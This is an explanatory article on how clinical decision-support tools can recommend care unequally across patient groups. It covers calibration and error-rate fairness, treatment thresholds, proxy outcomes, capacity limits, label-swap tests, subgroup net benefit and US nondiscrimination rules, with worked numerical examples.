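# Fairness of recommended care across patient groups in clinical decision-support tools

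## From a predicted risk to a recommended treatment

A clinical decision-support tool uses facts about a patient to suggest what a clinician should do next. Some of these tools are old and simple, such as an equation or a points score that a doctor can work out by hand, while others are machine-learning models that run inside the electronic health record. Fairness researchers have mostly studied whether the tools' predictions are equally good for patients of different races, sexes or incomes. But a tool's recommendation can affect whether a patient gets a drug, a scan, a place on a programme or nothing, and a tool whose predictions look fair can still make unfair recommendations.

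A decision-support tool first uses patient data to compute a prediction, such as a 10% chance of a heart attack within ten years. A threshold or rule then turns the prediction into a recommended action, such as offering a drug when the risk is above a certain level. The clinician and patient accept or ignore the recommendation. Their decision determines the care delivered, which affects the outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that many prediction models are used this way in medical protocols, with specific thresholds for specific actions.

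The steps that follow a prediction differ a great deal between tools. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes who reads a score, what they do in response and what harm each kind of error causes. Bedside nurses and rapid-response teams read a sepsis alert and respond with blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids. A patient whose sepsis is missed can die within hours, while too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones. Discharge planners read a readmission score and arrange home nursing visits and earlier follow-up for patients with high scores. A patient the score misses goes home without that help, while a false alarm uses up a visit that someone else needed.

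In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. Explicit treatment recommendations are a less common use. In a 2023 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 44% of hospitals with predictive models reported using them to recommend treatments. But a risk score with a threshold attached also recommends care, even if a hospital doesn't classify it as a treatment recommendation.

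### What the usual fairness checks guarantee

Evaluators commonly check a model for bias by measuring its performance separately for each subgroup and treating a difference as a sign of unfairness.

Calibration by subgroup requires a risk score to match the event rate in every subgroup: P(event | score = s, subgroup = a) = s for every score s and subgroup a. Among patients with a score of 10%, for example, about 10% of the men and about 10% of the women should have the event, and the same should hold for Black and white patients.

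In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) fitted models of diabetes risk to survey data on 18,000 American adults. They set the screening threshold at a 1.5% risk, above which a patient can typically expect to benefit from screening. A model that ignored race and ethnicity estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, so the patient would not be screened. Yet Asian patients with that estimated risk had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. A model that included race and ethnicity did not make this systematic error.

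However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish higher-risk members of a group from lower-risk ones, as it would if it gave every member the group's average risk.

The other property, equalised odds, requires a tool's error rates to match across subgroups. These are the false-negative rate, which is the share of people who will have the event but are not flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of people who will not have the event but are flagged. Equal false-negative rates mean that the tool misses sick patients no more often in one group than in another. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) ties equalised odds to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which here means that people with similar medical needs should have a comparable chance of being identified by the model.

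A tool can rarely have both properties at once. When a disease is more common in a group, more of the people who have it are far above the threshold and fewer are just below it, so the tool misses a smaller share of them. With the better diabetes model and a 1.5% threshold, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that 1.7% of white patients with diabetes would go unscreened, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian patients. More data would not solve this problem. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined several ways subgroups can differ and found that even the best possible predictor does not generally have equal error rates. The exception was a model without access to subgroup membership, when the groups differed only in how common the disease was. Roy and colleagues found the same conflict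 using synthetic patients. Recalibrating the scores for each group narrowed the error-rate gap in only 19 of 48 runs, while setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed it in all 48.

Checking calibration also gets harder once people act on the scores. Suppose a model correctly puts a subgroup at 10% risk, and because of that score every member takes a drug that prevents 30% of events. Then only 7% have the event, and the model appears to overestimate their risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one treatment, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed what happens to patients. Good calibration at a hospital that already uses the tool may therefore be a sign that the tool isn't helping patients.

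### The case for a single threshold

If an audit finds good calibration in every subgroup but unequal error rates, there is a strong argument that nothing is wrong. The argument starts from how treatment thresholds are set.

If a drug prevents a fixed share r of events, and its side effects do as much harm as h extra events per patient treated, then a patient with risk p gains r × p − h from treatment. The gain is positive when p is above h / r, so that is the right threshold for treatment. For example, if the drug prevents 30% of events and its side effects do as much harm as 2 extra events per 100 patients treated, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.30, or about 6.7%. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule in a more general form.

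If r and h are the same for everyone and the predictions are calibrated in every subgroup, then 6.7% is the best threshold for each subgroup considered separately. Using it for everyone is also easy to defend as equal treatment, because two patients with the same expected benefit get the same recommendation.

Forcing the error rates to match would undermine this. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes example, equalising the false-negative rates of white and Asian patients would require screening white patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients from 2.5%. Some white patients would then get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and some Asian patients would miss one that would help them. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) reports a similar problem in models of hospital death, long stays and readmission, where techniques for shrinking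 the differences between groups lowered performance across the board. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) found that equalising error rates in models for prescribing statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, gave no subgroup more benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

The argument seems right when its conditions hold, but they are demanding, and its defenders list most of them. The tool must predict a risk. Its model must be calibrated for the outcome that matters, and that outcome must be recorded equally well in every group. The harm of treatment must carry the same weight in every subgroup, and so must the benefit at any given risk. The clinic must be able to treat everyone above the threshold. A tool with acceptable predictions can still fail any of these conditions.

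### The tool predicts the wrong quantity

Evaluators can only check calibration against a recorded outcome, which may be a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. The diabetes survey included a blood test for all participants and recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with the disease. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the diagnoses alone, with race and ethnicity among the inputs. When they checked its scores against both the diagnoses and the blood tests, they found that it underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Access to care is probably part of the reason. Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed.

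This failure violates the first condition of the single-threshold argument. An auditor who had only the diagnoses would miss it, because they would check the model against the same faulty labels used to train it. The best-known example of this kind of failure is the use of health-care cost as a proxy for health need.

Accurate records can mislead too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a group of patients who have historically received poor care. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them than for similar patients elsewhere, because their past outcomes were worse. If clinicians then withhold an effective treatment because of the poor prognosis, these patients continue to receive poor care. The model predicted survival under the care these patients used to get, but clinicians needed a prediction of survival with proper care. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer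 to avoid over-treating patients whose predicted outcome is bad.

### The threshold suits one subgroup better

The risk threshold for recommending a treatment reflects a trade-off between benefit and harm that may suit one patient group but not another. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power*, a paper on trial methods, gives three reasons why one subgroup may gain more from a treatment than another. Patients in the first subgroup may face a higher risk without treatment, suffer fewer complications from it, or respond to it more strongly. A risk score captures only the first of these three differences.

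Complications can make the right treatment threshold differ between groups. Suppose the drug from the earlier calculation prevents 30% of events in everyone, but its side effects do as much harm as a 2-percentage-point rise in event risk in one group and a 4-point rise in another. The right thresholds are then 6.7% for the first group and 13.3% for the second. At a risk of 10%, treatment leaves the first group 1 point better off and the second 1 point worse off, even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

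Screening can also cause non-medical harm, such as unpaid time off work, which hurts an hourly worker more than a salaried one. Patients may also differ in how much they mind a side effect. Pfohl and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that equal value across subgroups at equal risk is a strong assumption. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each subgroup have its own treatment effect and best threshold.

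In practice, the main obstacle to separate thresholds is a lack of evidence. A hospital that wants them needs to know how the harms differ between groups, but tools that predict complications are much rarer than tools that predict disease. Without that knowledge, hospitals use a single threshold by default, and a lack of evidence is a weaker reason for using one than the argument above.

### Patients at equal risk benefit unequally

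Groups may also differ in how well the treatment works. For example, two groups could have the same, correctly predicted 10% risk of a heart attack, but a drug could prevent 30% of heart attacks in Group A and 15% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug, predicted and actual | 10% | 10% |
| Share of events the drug prevents | 30% | 15% |
| Reduction in risk | 3 points | 1.5 points |
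| Cost of side effects | 2 points | 2 points |
| Net effect of treatment | 1 point better | 0.5 points worse |
| Risk at which treatment breaks even | 6.7% | 13.3% |

With any single threshold below 10%, the tool recommends the drug to both groups. This does as much good as preventing 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients in Group A, but as much harm as causing 5 per 1,000 in Group B. Raising the threshold above 10% spares Group B but takes a useful drug away from Group A, so no single threshold is right for both.

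The tool can pass every usual check here. Its predictions are calibrated, its recommendations are identical for the two groups, and its error rates also match if the groups have the same spread of risks. The unfairness comes from how the drug then affects each group, and comparing predicted with observed risk cannot reveal this.

Rules based on predicted risk and predicted benefit can select different patients. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, compared two rules for offering statins, using survey data that represent 324.6 million Chinese adults. One rule treated everyone with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. The other treated everyone whose predicted risk would fall by at least 3.4 percentage points, a cut-off chosen so that both rules would prevent about the same number of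 events. Each rule selected roughly 50 million people, but of the 58.9 million eligible under at least one rule, only 68.9% were eligible under both. Another 9.7 million were eligible only under the risk rule, and 8.6 million only under the benefit rule. The study was a modelling exercise and counted only the benefit from lowering cholesterol.

The gap between targeting treatment by risk and targeting it by estimated benefit looks larger for blood pressure. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large American trial of intensive blood-pressure control. Patients with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, the usual high-risk target, gained 1.65 percentage points on average from intensive treatment. Patients for whom a machine-learning model estimated some benefit gained 9.36 points.

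The worked example assumes that benefit differs by race or sex at equal risk, which neither result shows. The original SPRINT analysis found no significant differences in effect across demographic groups. A later analysis found that the effect among Black participants varied with whether they lived alone, so race by itself would have been a crude guide to benefit. There is a fairly good case that risk is a poor proxy for individual benefit, but whether the error differs between demographic groups has to be shown for each treatment.

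Ordinary monitoring may miss harm when it falls on one patient group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example from palliative radiotherapy. To spare dying patients needless side effects, a hospital reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would gain most. The patients it turns away die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before. In the researchers' simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies of this type could raise the AUC, the standard measure of that ability, by more than 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

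### Capacity runs out before need does

Under the single-threshold argument, each patient's recommendation depends on that patient alone, but this stops being true when places are scarce. A clinic with 100 places serves the 100 patients with the highest scores, so the working threshold becomes the hundredth patient's score. Patients who score between the medically right threshold and the working one do not get a place. If one subgroup has more of its members in that range, more of them are left without one, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

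Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used data on 480,488 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, to model the risk of lung cancer within six years and choose who should get a CT scan. At the usual risk threshold of 1.5%, the models selected a little under 5% of people. The researchers then capped scans at 3% of the population, and later at 1%, and let the threshold for the most deprived fifth differ from everyone else's. They scored each group by its share of people free of lung cancer, with credit for cancers found by scans and a penalty for needless scans.

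Under the 3% cap, the best available ways of dividing the scans differed by only 0.8 points per 10,000 people in the score for the whole population, but by 4.2 for the most deprived fifth. Under the 1% cap, the differences were 0.7 and 2.8. So a health service could do noticeably more for its poorest patients with almost no reduction in the total score, but only if someone chose to. If the service simply ranks patients by risk, it makes that choice without anyone discussing it.

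This conflict does not arise when treatment is uncapped, because each group can then have its own best threshold without making anyone worse off. Even Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who defend a single threshold, accept that a fixed budget forces a trade-off between the total benefit and its distribution, and that no option is the correct one.

Scarcity can also reverse the rule. When ventilators run short, clinicians may reserve them for patients with a good predicted outcome, in which case a high predicted risk of death makes a patient less likely to get one.

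### The tool recommends directly and shows no risk

Some tools recommend a treatment without first predicting a risk. Statisticians call them individualised treatment rules or policies. The usual training method uses data on past patients, their treatments and their outcomes to search for the policy with the best expected outcome on average. The resulting policy takes a patient's characteristics and returns an action, such as "give drug A", or a probability of choosing that action. Neither output is a predicted risk, such as 10%, that can be compared with the share of similar patients who had the event. False negatives are also undefined, because the tool doesn't predict whether an event will occur.

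The single-threshold argument does not apply here. An auditor can still compare the recommended actions across subgroups, or the outcomes that follow from them. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these action fairness and outcome fairness, and stresses that equal actions need not lead to equal outcomes. Methods for this are less developed than methods for auditing predictions. Bian and colleagues note that most fairness research has dealt with prediction, and *FairITR* (2026) describes work on fair treatment rules as limited, especially where there are more than two treatments.

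*FairITR* proposes making treatment decisions independent of sensitive attributes such as race or sex. That is a demanding standard if the groups differ in how much treatment they need, and it resembles the equal decision rates that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues criticise in diabetes screening. A less strict option is to withhold the sensitive attribute from the policy, so that patients whose other recorded characteristics are identical get the same treatment. This does not correct a faulty outcome measure. If the policy was trained to minimise recorded diagnoses, and one group's disease often goes unrecorded, its recommendations will be biased, and the tool displays no risk score that could reveal the bias.

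## How differences in recommended care are measured

Researchers compare a tool's recommendations across patient groups in four main ways. They count how often the tool recommends care in each group, change the patient's group label on a case to see whether the recommendation changes, test a treatment policy against a formal definition of fairness, or add up the good and harm the recommendations do in each group. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that it treats groups equally means little unless it names the measure used.

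### Recommendation rates

The simplest measure is the share of each subgroup for whom the tool recommends the care in question. The raw gap between subgroups a and b is

P(recommended | subgroup = a) − P(recommended | subgroup = b).

If a tool refers 200 of 1,000 patients in Group A to a diabetes clinic and 150 of 1,000 in Group B, the raw gap is 5 percentage points. An auditor needs only the tool's output and each patient's group to calculate it. But the raw gap doesn't show whether the tool is unfair, because diabetes may be more common in Group A.

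The usual next step is to compare patients with equal need:

P(recommended | need = n, subgroup = a) − P(recommended | need = n, subgroup = b).

The measured difference in recommended care depends on how the auditor measures need. Suppose 400 patients in each group have diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed all 400 in Group A but only 300 in Group B, and the tool refers only patients with a diagnosis.

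| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals among all patients | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 5 points |
| Referrals among patients with a diagnosis | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | None |
| Referrals among patients with diabetes on a blood test | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 12.5 points |

An auditor who measures need by diagnosis would judge this tool fair, but one who measures it by blood test would find a gap more than twice as large as the raw gap. The survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used allowed both comparisons, but hospital records often contain only the diagnoses.

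Adjusting for past care can hide a gap in recommended care between patient groups. If one group has had fewer appointments and prescriptions because of poor access, an auditor who compares only patients with similar histories removes part of the difference they are trying to measure.

Need can also mean how ill a patient is, how likely a future event is, or how much the treatment would help. The statin and blood-pressure studies showed that selecting patients by risk identifies different people than selecting them by benefit. For a treatment decision, expected benefit seems the best definition, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Most audits have to use severity or risk instead.

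Even a good measure of need can be too coarse. A diabetes diagnosis, for example, covers both mild and severe cases, and a group with more severe cases should get more referrals. Auditors should also compare groups among patients who don't need the care, because a tool can fail a group by recommending too much care as well as too little.

### Label-swap tests

When auditors compare real patients, the groups may always differ in some way that the records don't show. A label-swap test avoids this problem by giving the tool the same case more than once with a different label. Two numbers summarise the result:

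flip rate = (cases that move up + cases that move down) / all paired cases

net gap = (cases that move up − cases that move down) / all paired cases

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 cases through a triage tool, first with the patient described as a man and then as a woman. The change raises the recommended urgency in 40 cases and lowers it in 10. The net gap (increases minus decreases) is 3%, but the flip rate (all changes) is 5%. If 25 cases had moved up and 25 down, the net gap would be zero, yet 50 patients would still get advice that depended on whether they were described as a man or a woman. A study that reports only the net gap can therefore miss a tool that is erratic but not consistently biased in one direction.

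The flip rate needs a baseline when a tool can give different answers to the same question, as language models do. An auditor can measure this baseline by running each case twice with the same label and counting the changes. If 4% of recommendations change between identical runs, most of a 5% flip rate is noise. Random changes affect the net gap less because they go up about as often as they go down. If each of the 50 flips in the first example were equally likely to go up or down, 40 or more would go up in fewer than one in 80,000 tests.

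A flip is sometimes correct. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, so a tool that ignored the patient's sex would be dangerous. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide when the label should matter. Insurance status is a clearer case because it has almost no bearing on which treatment is medically right, although it can determine which one the patient can afford.

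The main weakness of label-swap tests is that they detect only the effect of the label itself. They are easy to apply to an equation with a term for race, but a tool that doesn't use race has a flip rate of zero by construction, however much its recommendations differ between real Black and white patients. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services (2025) notes in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* that some pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate oxygen levels in patients of colour, who then get care late or not at all. A triage tool that relied on these readings but didn't use race would pass every label-swap test for race, because the error is already in the readings it receives.

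### Action fairness and outcome fairness

Bian and colleagues give formal definitions for treatment policies. They write π(a | s, x) for the probability that a policy π chooses action a for someone in subgroup s whose other recorded characteristics are x. A policy meets their "equal opportunity" version of action fairness if

π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)

for every action, every set of characteristics and every pair of subgroups. Two patients whose records differ only in subgroup must have the same chance of each recommendation. This is the property that a label-swap test checks. The name is confusing, because "equal opportunity" more often means equal true-positive rates in fairness research.

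Outcome fairness applies the same condition to what happens afterwards. If R is the outcome of interest, such as survival, then its expected value under the policy must match:

E(R | s, x) = E(R | s′, x).

Both definitions use the patient's record as it is. The counterfactual versions also consider what the record would have been if the patient had belonged to the other subgroup. Bian and colleagues use the example of Nancy, who applies for a university place with a test score of 59. If Nancy had been a man, the effects of gender on schooling might have led to a score of 50. Counterfactual action fairness requires the university to give Nancy with a 59 the same chance of admission as this imagined man with a 50.

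A medical record might contain the number of diagnosed conditions. A patient from a poor area might have one recorded diagnosis but would have had three with better access to doctors.

| | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Action fairness | The same recommendation as a patient from a rich area with one diagnosis | The same recommendation as this patient would get with a rich area's address and three diagnoses |
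| Outcome fairness | The same expected outcome as a patient from a rich area with one diagnosis | The same expected outcome as this patient would have with a rich area's address and three diagnoses |

The counterfactual versions can therefore catch bias in the records that a label-swap test would miss. But nobody observes the counterfactual record, so Bian and colleagues estimate it. They assume that each characteristic equals a subgroup average plus a personal deviation, and that the deviation would stay the same if the patient were in another subgroup. If patients in rich areas average two more diagnoses than patients in poor areas, the method adds two to the count of a patient from a poor area. This treats the whole average difference as an effect of where people live, and assumes that the effect is equally large for everyone. Some of the difference might have other causes, such as age.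 If an auditor gets this wrong, the test will require unequal treatment that isn't justified.

To measure how far a policy falls short, Bian and colleagues take the difference between subgroups for each set of characteristics, square it and average the results. For action fairness with two subgroups and two actions, the formula is

Δ₁ = E[π(1, X) − π(0, X)]²,

where π(s, X) is the probability of recommending treatment to someone in subgroup s. Suppose that for half of all patient profiles a policy recommends surgery to men with probability 0.8 and to women with probability 0.6, and that it does the reverse for the other half. Both sexes have an average rate of 0.7, but Δ₁ is 0.2², or 0.04. Like the flip rate, this measure counts differences in both directions. It doesn't show which group the policy favours.

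Equal recommendations can lead to unequal outcomes because patients differ in their ability to act on them. Bian and colleagues describe a job-training programme that might admit two groups equally, while problems with transport, caring duties or money keep more of one group from finishing. In the training data they analysed, one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of securing an internship.

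For example, a tool might refer all heart patients leaving hospital to a rehabilitation course that cuts the chance of readmission from 30% to 20%. If 80% of patients in Group A attend but only 50% in Group B can get there, readmission falls to 22% in Group A and 25% in Group B. The groups' outcomes differ by 3 percentage points even though the tool gave every patient the same recommendation.

The tool can close this gap only by harming patients. If it referred only 62.5% of Group A, half of that group would attend and both groups would have a readmission rate of 25%, but nobody in Group B would be better off. The only policy that is fair in both senses is to refer nobody, which leaves both groups' readmission rate at 30%.

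Bian and colleagues prove that one policy can meet the equal-opportunity form of both definitions only if there is no patient profile for which one group does better than the other under both actions. If Group B also had a higher readmission rate without the course, no policy could meet both definitions, not even referring nobody. Their method finds the fairest policies and then chooses the most beneficial of them, so in the rehabilitation example it would refer nobody. That seems to me a serious objection to using it in medicine without requiring some minimum level of benefit. The obvious remedy in this example is a bus to the clinic, which is outside the tool's control. Bian and colleagues tested their method on motor insurance and job training, not on patients.

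### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a tool's recommendations do, after subtracting the harm of unnecessary treatment. For a subgroup of n patients and a decision threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true positives, meaning patients the tool flags who have or will have the condition, and FP is the number of false positives. The weight t/(1 − t) comes from the threshold. A clinic that treats at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

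Suppose the threshold is 10% and the tool produces 60 true and 180 false positives per 1,000 patients in Group A. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.180/9 = 0.040, which is as good as finding 40 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives. In Group B, the tool produces 40 true and 90 false positives per 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.090/9 = 0.030. Group A benefits more from the tool even though it has twice as many false positives.

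Net benefit depends on how common a disease is, so a gap between groups can reflect a difference in health rather than in the quality of the recommendations. The tool's higher net benefit in Group A therefore doesn't show that it serves Group A better. If 80 patients per 1,000 in Group A have the condition, a perfect tool would achieve a net benefit of 0.080 there, and this one achieves half of that. If only 45 per 1,000 have it in Group B, the tool achieves two-thirds of the possible benefit there.

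Net benefit also depends on using the right threshold for each group. If side effects are worse in Group B and the right threshold there is 20%, each false positive cancels out a quarter of a true positive. The same recommendations have a net benefit of 0.0175 instead of 0.030. The calculation also assumes that clinicians follow the recommendations and that every true-positive patient benefits equally.

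Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue for net benefit as a fairness measure because the usual methods tend to level down, often making an algorithm worse for the groups it serves well instead of improving it for the groups it serves badly. Net benefit makes this visible, since levelling down lowers one group's score without raising the other's. The researchers don't ask for equal scores, because a model that does more good in a group with worse health can narrow the health gap, and making its benefits equal could then be counterproductive.

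Researchers applied subgroup net benefit to a model that selects people for a lifestyle programme to prevent type 2 diabetes, and to the lung cancer screening model from UK Biobank. They recommend that developers report the measure routinely when they build and test prediction models. This seems like good advice, because the measure is easy to calculate from data that developers already have and is closer to what patients care about than an error rate.

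### When a higher rate is an advantage

All of these measures can show a difference, but whether the difference is unfair depends on the decision. Fairness questions arise most clearly when patients would prefer one decision over the other whatever their true risk. For example, patients generally want to be chosen for a scarce donor organ or a place on a support programme, but don't want a high score if it leads to involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse.

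In many medical decisions, such as whether to take a statin, the patient and doctor both want an accurate risk score, not the highest or lowest possible one. No other patient loses out if this patient takes the drug. If a tool recommends statins to 40% of one group and 30% of another, and its recommendations are right for both groups, neither has a complaint. The concern is bias in the predictions, which would lead to worse decisions for one group.

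The boundary between decisions where accuracy is in everyone's interest and those where patients compete isn't always clear. Doctors have used the same kidney-function estimate to set drug doses, which is the first kind, and to place patients on transplant lists, which is the second.

More care is also not always better. Wealthier communities have higher recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer partly because doctors there look for these cancers more often, and some of the tumours they find would never have caused harm. A tool trained on these records could recommend even more screening for wealthy patients, which might hurt them as well as the poorer patients whose cancers go unfound. Raising everyone to the highest rate would be the wrong way to close this gap. This is one reason to compare groups by net benefit rather than recommendation rates when a treatment has real side effects.

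### Where a gap arises

A gap in delivered care can come from the tool's flags or from clinicians' responses to them. If clinicians treat only patients whom the tool flags, then

P(treated) = P(flagged) × P(acted on | flagged).

Suppose a tool flags 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, and clinicians act on 40% of the flags in each group. Then 20% of Group A and 16% of Group B get treatment, and the 4-point gap is due entirely to the difference in flagging. If the tool had instead flagged 50% of both groups and clinicians had acted on 40% of the flags in Group A but 32% in Group B, the gap would be the same. But it would be due to how clinicians responded to the flags, and changing the tool's threshold would not address that.

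When both steps differ between groups, the split depends on which group's action rate the auditor uses. If the tool flags 40% of Group B and clinicians act on only 30% of those flags, 12% of the group gets treatment and the gap grows to 8 points. Flagging accounts for 4 of these points with Group A's action rate and 3 with Group B's. A common compromise is to average the two, which attributes 3.5 points to flagging and 4.5 to clinicians.

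Clinicians also treat patients whom the tool didn't flag. If they treat 10% of unflagged patients in the original example, the total treatment rates become 25% and 22%, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3. An audit of the recommendations alone would overstate the difference in care.

Equal action rates can be misleading too. If the tool flags only the sickest members of Group B, clinicians should act on a larger share of those flags than they do in Group A, and a 40% rate in both groups would hide a failure to do so. An auditor therefore has to consider patients' need at each step. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), a study of electronic alerts by patient race and sex, also separates how often patients trigger alerts from how often clinicians act on them.

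### Small subgroups and null results

Every measured gap is an estimate, which can be very rough for small groups. Suppose a tool recommends treatment to 50% of 400 white patients and 45% of 40 Black patients with the same need. The gap is 5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points against Black patients to 11 points in their favour. A standard significance test would find no statistically significant difference. But the data are also consistent with a large and harmful gap, so this result does not show that the tool treats the groups equally.

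To show equality, an auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points and a recommendation rate of 50%, this takes about 770 patients with the relevant need in each group, even if the observed rates match exactly.

Samples become even smaller when patients are grouped by several characteristics at once. If a hospital sees 10,000 patients, of whom 10% are Black, 50% are women and 20% have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, it might see only 100 Black women with Medicaid. If a fifth of them need the treatment, the sample is 20. Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the tool is perfectly fair.

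In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule for choosing whether to fix the model, collect more data, monitor or do nothing when a gap is uncertain. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the number of positive cases in the subgroup. In their simulations, it reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone.

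If strong evidence is always required, there may never be enough of it for the smallest groups, and the answer for them would always be to collect more data. Fan and Wang allow the standard of evidence to vary with the stakes and how easily a decision can be reversed. A hospital could reasonably act on weak evidence for a cheap and harmless fix, such as an extra check by a nurse.

### How often anyone checks

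Published studies of decision-support tools have rarely reported equity analyses. "Re-Aiming Equity Evaluation in Clinical Decision Support", a review in the *Annals of Surgery*, found them in only 5 of 84 evaluations of surgical tools (6%), according to the University of Minnesota's *Recommendations for Equitably Evaluating Clinical Decision Support*. The review's search ended in August 2021 and covered one specialty, so the figure may be out of date and may not apply to other specialties.

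More recent reviews don't suggest the problem has gone away. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, still cites the 6% figure and concludes that routine clinical practice lacks established systems for checking AI tools by subgroup and auditing them after deployment. That review included only 29 sources, most screened by one person. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (2026) found that research on surgical AI is still mostly about prediction, with little evidence on how the tools affect decisions, clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes. Without that evidence, nobody can compare the effects across subgroups.

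This is compatible with the survey in which 74% of American hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated models for bias. Hospitals can run checks without publishing them, and a check for bias may cover only a model's predictions.

### What US law asks of users

American hospitals and insurers have a legal reason to look for differences in recommended care. In May 2024, the US health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) includes a section on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including paper flowcharts and machine-learning models.

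*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the section's three requirements. Organisations must not use decision-support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools take any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two requirements in May 2025.

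The rule doesn't require a particular measure of fairness or set a maximum gap. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, what counts as reasonable depends on the organisation's size and resources, what it could have known about the tool, whether it used the tool as intended and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small practice. The office suggests asking vendors which inputs a tool uses, letting staff override recommendations and auditing tools once they are in use. It also suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with the race, sex or other protected characteristic entered, which amounts to a label-swap test.

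A tool that doesn't take race as an input can still recommend less care to Black patients, for example because it learned from incomplete diagnoses. The general ban applies to the use of such a tool, but on a plain reading the duty to identify tools does not cover it. The office may take a broader view, since it lists pulse oximeters, which don't take race as an input either, among the tools that may require mitigation.

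Two legal changes since then have left Section 92.210 in place. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The department will now pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI, although it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes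 that the change applies only to Title VI and leaves the text of 92.210 as it was. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the department may come to read that ban more narrowly too. A hospital that finds a racial gap in a tool's recommendations must still make reasonable efforts if the tool uses race, but it probably faces less risk of enforcement than it did in 2025.

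The rule doesn't mention insurance status, so a tool that recommends less care to patients with Medicaid breaks it only if the difference also amounts to discrimination on a listed ground, such as race or disability.

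## A care-management algorithm that ranked patients by cost

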